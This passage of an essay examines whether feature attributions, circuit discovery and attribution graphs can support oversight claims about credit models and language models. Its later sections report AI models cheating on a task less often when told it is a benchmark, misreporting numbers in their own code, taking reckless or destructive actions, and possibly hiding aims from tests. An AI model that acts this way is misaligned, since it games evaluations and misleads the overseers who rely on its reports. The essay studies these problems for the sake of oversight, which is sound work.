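Even if everyone agreed on SHAP and on the first reference applicant, who earns €5,000, the refused applicant couldn't tell from her share for income whether earning more would help. Her share is −4 because her income of €3,000 gets four points fewer than the reference applicant's. Under the lender's formula, a rise of €500 a month would add a point. A second lender might award 6 points for an income of €3,000, only 5 for €3,500, and then steadily more up to 10 for €5,000. Her share would still be 6 − 10 = −4, but the same rise would lower her score by a point.

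*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the shares are complete, meaning that they add up to the total being explained. Second, if a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

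The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the reference includes values beyond the range of changes she is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich set of models, which can behave in either of the ways in question near her value and bend as needed further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now take any test that uses only the shares to decide whether the score rises or falls as income increases. Its sensitivity is the chance that it recognises a falling score, and its specificity is the chance that it recognises a rising one, each for the model on which it does worst. The theorem states that

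specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no such test can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The same limit applies to tests of whether the model responds to an input at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival result. That inference is unsafe without further knowledge of the model.

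The theorem doesn't apply when the model is known to be linear, like the toy lender's. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes. A sceptic might add that the theorem only describes the worst case, and that training may rarely produce a model whose output dips just above an applicant's income.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the shares had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images. The networks trained on tables were small, but the results suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

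SHAP's shares account for a difference from a reference and aren't meant to predict the effect of a change, but many applicants will read "income: −4" as advice. Lenders can remove some of the danger by building models in which a higher income never lowers the score. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), the work behind Wells Fargo's procedure for credit refusals, includes such one-way effects among the desirable properties of credit models. This design guarantees the direction of the effect, but the applicant still doesn't know whether an extra €500 would be enough.

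### When the provider has a stake in the choice

Bordt and colleagues distinguish two settings in which people ask for explanations. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug a model, scientists explore data, or a company develops a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A bank that expects a refused customer to challenge its decision has good reason to prefer an explanation difficult to challenge.

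Having several explanations helps an engineer. If one attribution points to income and another to loans, she can check both records, and the extra check takes an hour at most. But a provider with a stake in the outcome can choose which explanation to disclose.

Suppose the toy lender would rather not draw attention to the points it awards for years at an address, because they count against people new to the country. It could compare every refused applicant with someone who barely qualified and had lived at their address just as long. The share for address would then always be zero. Every share would be exact, but a regulator who read 10,000 refusal notices would find no mention of the address.

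The lender in this example doesn't falsify anything. The provider chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data, and can defend each choice as reasonable. Researchers have shown that a provider can also manipulate explanations deliberately, but Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that. They conclude that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are pointless or even harmful in adversarial settings, and that an examiner who can query the model should test it directly instead.

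"Pointless" is too strong for some uses. If the toy lender tells the applicant to close a loan and she does, it will approve her, whatever its motives for choosing that advice. It could also tell her about all three single changes. When there are more than 100 counterfactuals, someone has to select which to give, but even a self-serving selection can include advice that works.

The interests of lenders and applicants also partly overlap. Banks make money by lending, and the bank representative interviewed by Hong and colleagues wanted to help refused customers qualify. The degree of cooperation therefore depends on how the explanation is used, as well as on who is involved. A refusal notice serves a fairly cooperative purpose when it helps someone reapply, but if that person suspects discrimination, it becomes evidence in a dispute, and the lender has already chosen its contents.

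### Whether a rule can fix the choice in advance

A lender couldn't tailor its explanations to each case if a rule fixed the method and the reference before anyone applied. US credit law has no such rule. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the official commentary on Regulation B, which governs refusal notices, requires no particular method. As examples of a reference, the commentary gives the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score and the average for all applicants.

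For these notices, Shanklin and colleagues favour a natural rule: the reference applicant must have only just qualified. For the toy lender, that rule does not settle which explanation to give. The three applicants below all score exactly 4, and comparing the refused applicant with each one gives a different input as the only reason for the refusal.

| Reference applicant | Share for income | Share for loans | Share for address |
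|---|---|---|---|
| €4,500 a month, two loans, one year | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| €3,000 a month, one loan, one year | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| €3,000 a month, two loans, four years | 0 | 0 | −3 |

A stricter rule could require the point on the approval boundary closest to the refused applicant, one of the options Nair and colleagues discuss, but it would also have to fix the units, because distance depends on them. If the lender measures income in thousands of euros and uses ordinary straight-line distance, the closest point differs from her by €429 in monthly income, about two-thirds of a loan, and under three months at her address, and loans get the largest share. If it measures income in tens of thousands, income gets nearly the whole share. The rule would also have to specify how to treat fractions of a loan.

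Averaging over many real applicants avoids such oddities. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested two ways of doing this on simulated credit records, with a model that refused the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. Both compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. The first chose the 50 at random, and the second chose those the model had sorted most similarly to the applicant. Switching from the first to the second changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of refused applicants.

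The table shows the largest such change they found. Shares are in log-odds of default, and a positive share counts against the applicant.

| Group of inputs | Against random narrow passers | Against similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Card and other revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| The other three groups together | −0.44 | 0.01 |

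This applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit. The random group also used 53 per cent on average, so the applicant's borrowing didn't stand out, but only about half of that group had any late payments. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27 per cent of their credit, so borrowing became the main difference.

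A notice with two reasons would list late payments and the age of the credit file under the first policy, and revolving credit and late payments under the second. The file was 24 years old, and its age counted against the applicant because Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built an unusual interaction into the simulation. Even an exact reason can therefore look strange to the person who receives it.

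The 32 per cent comes from simulated records and concerns only the leading reason. In some notices that list several reasons, only the order would change. Still, the result suggests that the law's purpose may not be enough to select the reference, because both policies use applicants who narrowly passed, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend. One compares the applicant with narrow passers in general, and the other with narrow passers who have a similar record. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the choice between them as a matter of policy that can't be settled mathematically.

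A rule for choosing among explanations is easier to write for a single, narrow purpose. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) describes a fixed procedure for advising rejected applicants. It compares the applicant with someone the model would accept by a small margin, favouring people who are similar to the applicant and whose advantage comes mostly from a few differences. It gives almost no weight to comparisons that rest on age, because applicants can't change their age. This is sensible for advice, but an investigator who suspected age discrimination would need the comparisons that the procedure avoids.

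*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) chooses a reference for that other purpose. It replaces a candidate's protected characteristics, or inputs that stand in for them, with those of the most favoured group and checks whether the score changes. It rejects the average candidate as a reference, arguing that a decision that used no protected information could still appear biased. That argument is weak, since replacing an input the model doesn't use has no effect under any reference. But the favoured group does fit the auditor's question of whether the candidate would have fared better as a member of that group.

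Even with the method and reference rule fixed, the lender still chooses the model. This choice may matter less than Bordt and colleagues feared. When Sudjianto and Burakov rebuilt their model with two other software packages and kept the same reference applicants, the leading reason stayed the same for 94 to 97 per cent of refused applicants. But their models were all of one type, with similar settings and 100,000 training records, whereas Bordt and colleagues compared different types of model on small datasets. Changing the software also affected who qualified as a reference, and with one package about a fifth of the original reference applicants no longer qualified.

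A published rule would let an auditor recompute the reasons and catch a lender that departed from it, but it would be a poor safeguard if the lender wrote it. The toy lender could publish a definite rule in advance and apply it to everyone: "Compare each refused applicant with someone who barely qualified and has lived at their address for equally long." It would then never have to mention how long an applicant had lived at their address.

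## Whether two analysts would report the same circuit

Finding a circuit takes a series of decisions, although it seems to leave the provider of an explanation less room for choice than a feature attribution does. A circuit describes connections inside the model, and researchers test it by altering those connections. Circuit analyses are starting to reach compliance departments. Glassbox, a software toolkit, already turns them into drafts of the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An overseer who reads such a document needs to know whether a second competent analyst would have reported the same circuit.

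### Finding the circuit that completes a name

The standard test case is a sentence for the small language model GPT-2 small to finish: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model gets there. In outline, circuit discovery on this task has six steps:

1. Choose a metric. The usual one is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on sentences like this and prefers the right name 99.3 per cent of the time.
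2. Write altered sentences with three unrelated names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi. No name is repeated, so there is no longer a right answer.
3. Disable one connection. The analyst runs the model on the original sentence but replaces what one component sends to another with what it would have sent on an altered sentence.
4. Score the connection by how much the output changes.
5. Keep the connections that score above a threshold and disable the rest.
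6. Run what is left and see how much of the preference for "Mary" survives.

Like the reference applicant in a feature attribution, the altered sentences determine what the analyst compares the original with.

Wang and colleagues did much of this by hand. They focused on attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another, and found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce attention to "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. When the team disabled the copying heads, backup heads that are normally idle took over the copying.

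Backup components make a circuit hard to define, for the same reason that the applicant with two grounds for refusal was hard to advise. In Glassbox's published example for this sentence, the circuit alone preserves roughly 80 per cent of the model's preference for "Mary", but removing the circuit reduces that preference by only 37 per cent.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that automates the disabling and scoring. It goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one if doing so changes the output by less than the threshold.

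### The analyst's choices

Automation speeds up the search, but somebody still has to choose the settings.

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Logit difference, the share of right answers, or the change in all the model's predictions |
| What to disable | Whole components or single connections |
| What to put in its place | Zero, random noise, an average, or the value from an altered sentence |
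| Where to do it | At every word or only at certain words |
| Which way to test | Damage a normal run or repair a damaged one |
| What to keep | A higher or lower threshold |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. It then retested the name circuit, which had recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference under the original test. Under other reasonable tests, the score could rise above 100 per cent or fall below zero.

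A circuit's score even depends on whether the analyst averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so an analyst who averages first finds that the circuit recovers 100 per cent of the difference. An analyst who first calculates a percentage for each sentence gets 75 and 200, which average 137.5. When Miller and colleagues switched to this second method, the name circuit's score rose substantially.

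Some of these disagreements occur because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny model built so that they knew exactly how it worked. It calculates what proportion of the characters so far in a text are "x". One of its connections carries only information about each character's position. Replacing the connection's value with zero destroys that information and breaks the model, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit. But replacing it with the value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text, so by that test the connection can be left out. When the researchers defined the correct circuit according to the replacement method used, all three discovery programs they tried found it perfectly.

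So some of the variation between analysts is legitimate. An analyst who wants to include the parts that make GPT-2 small output a name at all should use zeros, and one who only wants to know how it picks the right name should use averages. The variation becomes a problem when an analyst writes "this circuit produces the answer" without saying which question they were asking.

Other variation is harder to defend. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the data or settings of a popular discovery method could produce very different circuits. They recommend treating a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, present a discovery method that substantially reduces the variation from drawing a new batch of similar sentences.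 Variation from rewording the sentences is harder to reduce, because differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits in the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the data, but this would not help two analysts who had chosen different metrics.

There may be no single right circuit to find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exhaustive search of small networks trained on logic functions, done partly by the same group as the statistical-estimation work. The search found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several interpretations of each circuit. All of them met the field's usual criteria for an explanation.

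### One statement, 15,840 ways of reaching it

A study from August 2026 measured how this variation would affect a regulatory filing. Its author, who also develops Glassbox, published the plan and the criteria for success before running the main experiment. The study used GPT-2 small and the name task. It combined options for seven of the analyst's choices, including the discovery method, the metric, the replacement value and the random seed, which gave 15,840 combinations, or specifications. Every option came from a published implementation.

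A fixed program then converted each circuit into a standard statement for the EU documentation, based on features such as the circuit's size and the layers it occupied. Only 7,561 specifications produced a statement. The main result is the flip rate:

flip rate = pairs of specifications whose statements differ ÷ all pairs of specifications

Suppose ten analysts study the same model. Four file one statement, three file a second, and three file a third. The analysts form 45 pairs, of which six agree on the first statement, three on the second, and three on the third. The other 33 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 73 per cent.

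The study's actual flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement came from 41.1 per cent of the specifications, and the two most common statements contradicted each other. An auditor who repeated a company's analysis with her own defensible settings, picked at random from those that worked, would reach the company's statement only about one time in four.

A regulator could try to reduce this disagreement by prescribing some of the settings. Fixing the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4 per cent. Circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, mattered more. It resulted from the rule for setting the threshold, so it wasn't one of the seven choices. When the study removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent.

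That figure is still above the limit set in advance, and it overstates how consistent circuits of most sizes were. The table compares the discovered circuits with random sets of connections at six of the ten sizes.

| Connections in the circuit | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
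| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

At every size up to 2,000 connections, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs disagreed. The average is lower because more than a third of the specifications produced circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and all the statements within each of those two sizes were identical.

At every size up to 200 connections, discovered circuits gave more consistent statements than random circuits did, so the discovery methods were finding something about the model. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits were more consistent, probably because large random samples of connections spread across the network in much the same way. The random circuits' statements agree, but they contain no information about how GPT-2 small chooses a name.

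The 73.2 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation. It gives every specification equal weight, although real analysts would favour some combinations and might never use others. More than half of the specifications produced no statement, and these failures were unevenly spread across the metrics. One of the seven discovery methods did not run on the software library's own standard task. Some pairs of specifications addressed different questions, as in Miller and colleagues' example, so it is not surprising that their answers differed, but a reader of the filing would see only one of those answers.

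The study's largest limitation is that it covers one small model and one task. A bigger model has more layers and connections for analysts to disagree about, but its mechanism might also be more distinct. The author has registered a plan to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, and has promised to publish the result whatever it is. The author had not yet run that experiment when the study appeared.

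### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two analysts can report different circuits for the same mechanism, and both can be correct. If a network contains two interchangeable routes to an answer, a discovery program that removes unneeded connections will drop one of them, and a trivial difference in the data can determine which.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They gave five Pythia models sequences of unrelated words in which a pattern repeats, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should output "D". The task stayed the same, but the words came from four groups, ranging from rarer to more common, or from a mixed sample. Three extractions for each combination of model and word sample gave 75 circuits. The team checked that the circuits could do the task, and in the four larger models each one kept at least 80 per cent of the full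 model's accuracy.

The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three extractions from the same group of words. But when a circuit found with one sample of words was tested on another sample from the same group, its accuracy was 99 to 102 per cent of the original. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped activations between runs on rare and common words, the models still gave the expected answer at least 94 per cent of the time.

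These tests could have missed a real difference, so the team built a case where one existed. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling an answer memorised in training, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six networks, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller experiment on grammar, in which models chose between "is" and "are", gave results similar to those from the copying task.

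The filing study has a reply. If its circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. On average, two circuits agreed about 60 per cent of the time, but circuits can agree that often by chance. Two unrelated circuits that are each right on 72 per cent of sentences would both be right on 52 per cent and both wrong on 8 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

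Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The circuits in the filing study had a kappa of 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. They also shared few connections, with a median overlap of 4 per cent, although differences in size limit how high overlap can be. A circuit of 10 connections can overlap by at most 0.1 per cent with one of 10,000.

The low kappa shows that these circuits were not interchangeable, but it's weaker evidence that GPT-2 small has several mechanisms for the task. Average accuracy rose from 51 per cent, about the same as guessing between the two names, to 95 per cent as the circuits grew. A third of the statements came from circuits with only 10 connections. Two circuits that can't do the task will fail on different sentences, and neither is a serious explanation of how the model does it. For the most accurate circuits,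 kappa depends on a few errors, which could come from the disabling procedure.

The same correction weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' results. They report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. But their circuits averaged between 88 and 96 per cent accuracy in the four larger models, and unrelated circuits with that accuracy would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent of examples. Their case depends much more on the experiments that moved circuits and activations between conditions. The filing study reports no equivalent experiments.

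Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the words and kept the discovery settings the same, whereas the filing study changed the settings. One mechanism could well lie behind the many circuits that competent analysts find with the same method, and different methods could still lead to contradictory filings. Testing whether the contradictory statements describe one mechanism would require running the exchange experiments on the circuits that perform well.

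Even if every circuit reflected the same mechanism, telling an overseer the size and location of one circuit would still be misleading if an equally good circuit had a different size and location. Bayat Makou and colleagues advise against treating a single discovered circuit as the mechanism. They recommend extracting circuits several times, keeping the connections that appear in most of them, and testing a circuit with every connection outside it disabled. The last step matters because many studies leave on all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including ones the discovery program did not select. In the largest Pythia model, this more lenient test raised the accuracy of one set of connections by 85 percentage points.

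### A test for filing a circuit

The filing study proposes that a company measure this variation before it files a claim. The company would:

- list the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each option;
- publish the program that turns a circuit into a statement, which must give the same output every time and can't be a language model;
- run all the specifications and calculate the flip rate and the share that support the most common statement;
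- report how many specifications failed, and break the results down by factors such as circuit size.

The company may file a claim if

share supporting the most common statement ≥ 1 − tolerance

If a regulator tolerated disagreement from 10 per cent of specifications, nine in ten would have to support the same statement. In the name task, 41.1 per cent did, so it would pass only if the regulator tolerated disagreement from almost 59 per cent.

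This approach would spare a regulator from deciding which metric or replacement value is correct. But the regulator would have to check the list of choices, because a company could improve its score by leaving out options that give different results. The same weakness arises when a lender writes its own rule for choosing reference applicants.

A statement can also pass the test without being true. In the filing study, random circuits of the same size all led to the same statement once they had 1,000 or more connections, so they would pass even if the tolerance were zero. A regulator would therefore need the company to show that its circuit performs the task and that random circuits of the same size don't support the same statement.

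A researcher can tolerate a much higher flip rate than the recipient of a filing can. If two settings give different circuits, she can run both, disable each circuit in turn and see what the model does. The disagreement may itself be a discovery, as when Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name and found that others took over. The company that wrote the filing may have tried several specifications, each of which could be backed by a published paper, but the recipient gets one statement and usually has no way to see the others.

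## What an explanation leaves out

Even if every analyst agreed on a circuit, an overseer could read an accurate description of it and miss the most important fact about the model, because that fact lay outside the circuit. Such an explanation is incomplete in that it omits something that mattered to the output. It can still be complete in the sense common in work on feature attribution, where the contributions listed must add up to the output being explained.

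### Explanations that add up

The toy lender could give an explanation that is complete in the adding-up sense and still hide the points it gives for years at an address. It could do this by choosing reference applicants who had lived at their addresses for as long as the applicant had. The shares would then add up exactly to the gap in scores, with none assigned to years at the address.

Circuits can have a similar gap when they omit a second route to the same behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats the connections between components as logic gates. At an AND gate the output requires both components, at an OR gate either is enough, and at an ADDER gate each contributes part of the output. Which components an analyst finds depends on whether she damages them in a working run or repairs them in a damaged one.

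| Gate | Damage one component | Repair one component |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The output fails | The output stays broken |
| OR | The output survives | The output recovers |
| ADDER | The output weakens | The output partly recovers |

An analyst who only damages components one at a time will miss both sides of an OR gate, and one who only repairs them will miss both sides of an AND gate. The paper's method combines the two tests to find all three kinds of gate.

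### Finding a fault and ruling one out

An engineer who traces a wrong refusal to a duplicate loan record can leave out everything else about the model, because she needs only one true cause that she can fix. Overseers often need to know that something is absent, for example that the lender used no forbidden factor or that a language model has no harmful aim. Although one case can disprove such a claim, explaining a single case can't establish it, because anything the explanation leaves out could make the claim false.

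Suppose an auditor checks 300 of the lender's decisions, chosen independently and at random, and finds no use of a forbidden factor. If the lender used one in a proportion *p* of all its decisions, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1 per cent

For a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year, the clean result is therefore compatible with about 1,000 decisions that used the forbidden factor. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's check never misses. If it catches only half of the true cases, the bound doubles:

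(1 − 0.5*p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 2 per cent

For small rates, the bound is close to 3 ÷ (number of checks × share of true cases caught). Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean checks with a perfect detector, or 60,000 with one that misses half of true cases.

For an engineer, 300 checks are plenty. If a fault affects 1 per cent of decisions, she has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and one example is enough to start an investigation.

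The auditor's bounds also require the checks to be independent, which they rarely are. Suppose her 300 test prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten originals, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a prompt. She then effectively has ten independent checks, and the upper bound is 26 per cent. A detector's misses may not be independent either. For example, a monitor may miss the same motive every time.

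The checks must also resemble ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. Thousands of checks that included the line would estimate the 7 per cent rate precisely without revealing the 34 per cent rate. This was a quick experiment with one task and one added sentence, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

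The same tests show how easily a reviewer can dismiss a correct detection. After skimming the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, peralice suspected the grader was faulty because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

### How much of a model attribution graphs explain

For a claim about the whole of a model, an overseer needs to know how much of it the available methods can explain. One of the most ambitious methods is the attribution graph, which maps the intermediate steps between a prompt and an output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method works as follows:

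1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the layers in which the model processes information at each word. Theirs had 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.
2. They run a prompt through this replacement, but copy the original model's attention patterns.
3. Wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's, they add an "error node" to make up the difference.
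4. They trace which features influence which, remove the weak ones and group similar ones by hand.
5. They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

When Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

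*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the replacement model reproduces the original model exactly on a given prompt because error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. The graph is therefore complete, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. In related work with sparse autoencoders, removing some of the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable part of the circuit could not work without them.

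By their own rough judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the examples they published are successes. Because their method copies the model's attention patterns, its graphs can't show why the model drew on one word rather than another.

Later work reports two scores for how much of a graph consists of features. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only the influence that travels from prompt to output without passing through an error node. If every node took 90 per cent of its input from features, only 59 per cent of the influence along a five-step path would avoid error nodes (0.9⁵).

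*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for making these graphs, reports high scores on two small models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from November 2026 for a larger model.

| Source | Model | Completeness score | Replacement score | Variation in activations left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 | 20–30% |
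| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.902 | 0.617 | 27% |

The last figure for Qwen is an average over 36 layers. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed the same number of active features in every layer, more than 40 per cent of the variation in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained. Their new method shifted features to the layers that were harder to explain, but the unexplained share in layers 15 to 19 fell by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Lindsey and colleagues typically found the more abstract concepts in the middle of their graphs, so the biggest gaps may be where an overseer would most want to look for a model's aim.

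Even a high replacement score doesn't mean the features could replace the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the score as a measure of reconstruction, or how closely the features imitate the activations. A harder test is to run the replacement without error nodes and compare its predictions with the original's, since a full explanation should produce the behaviour by itself. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that a replacement model gives the same top prediction as the original on only about half of prompts.

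A method that works on a quarter of prompts can still help an engineer, who can turn to another tool when it fails. It is much less useful to an overseer who wants to rule out a harmful aim. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has such an aim, and a search would reveal it one time in four. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7 per cent (0.075 ÷ 0.975). Lindsey and colleagues write of their own method that, in a formal argument that a model is safe, finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update".

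### Internal evidence in two system cards

Developers already give outsiders some evidence about their models' internals in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Two of Anthropic's 2026 cards show what readers get. Anthropic may not be typical. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that interpretability research at the largest other laboratories has moved away from ambitious work on circuits.

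The first card, from June, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. The model also didn't always say so when it was aware of being graded.

Those are positive findings, but the card's readers also need the negative claim that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through aims of its own. Anthropic rated this alignment risk very low for Fable 5. In July, it gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating, stating that the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties". By September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. So the models' behavior led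 Anthropic to revise its negative claim, although it had been examining their internals for months.

The second card, from November, covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company looked for signs that Mythos 5.2 knew it was being tested. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked that awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

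| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic examined | The model's internals during reckless or destructive actions | Internal readings from audit transcripts |
| What it found | Signs that the model knew the actions were transgressive | Signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test shaped a choice |
| What it concluded | Very low alignment risk, a rating it later raised to low for newer models | Awareness of tests affects confidence in the model's safety |
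| What outsiders could check | The card's reporting and the model's behaviour | The same |

If such an audit produced 300 clean transcripts, about 129 of them would show how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. The other 171 would give an upper bound of 1.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent, provided that they resembled ordinary use and the detector missed nothing.

In the post, cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, and that its wording leaves even the frequency unclear. An outsider can investigate the effect on behaviour without seeing inside the model. The cheating experiment did so within days of the release, using Fable 5.2, which according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with added safeguards. But checking the 43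 per cent would require the transcripts, the activations and the judge, none of which are available to someone who can only send prompts to the model.

Outside reviews have concentrated on questions other than whether a model has a harmful aim. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the transparency and verifiability of several companies' cards, but did not evaluate the models. For the September card, METR's external testing supported Anthropic's findings about how fast AI was accelerating its research.

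The basis for the negative claim may also be in another document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the alignment risk as low and refers readers to a risk report from August. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November card's section on alignment risk as a "delta", or change from an earlier assessment. Reporting only the change avoids repetition, but a reviewer has to check the earlier assessment too.

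### Whether anyone can show that a harmful aim is absent

Seth and Sankarapu argue that even well-designed behavioural tests can't verify that a model has no hidden aim. A model that conceals the aim during every test produces the same results as a model that never had it. They accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model stays within limits on bias or has some capability. But they say governments have begun to demand evidence that models have no hidden aims, which must come from inside the model. Their account of what governments demand is less well supported than their logic, since they checked only four of the 21 entries in their inventory of laws, guidelines and company frameworks against the primary text.

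The internal evidence they cite includes probes that caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. If a probe that accurate checked 300 responses and flagged none, the upper bound on the rate of deception would still be close to 1 per cent. But 300 honest responses would set off three false alarms on average, and the chance of none is only about 5 per cent. A reviewer would therefore have to investigate the alarms before she could make a negative claim. The catch rate was also measured on deception that researchers knew about, and it could be much lower for a kind they had not thought of.

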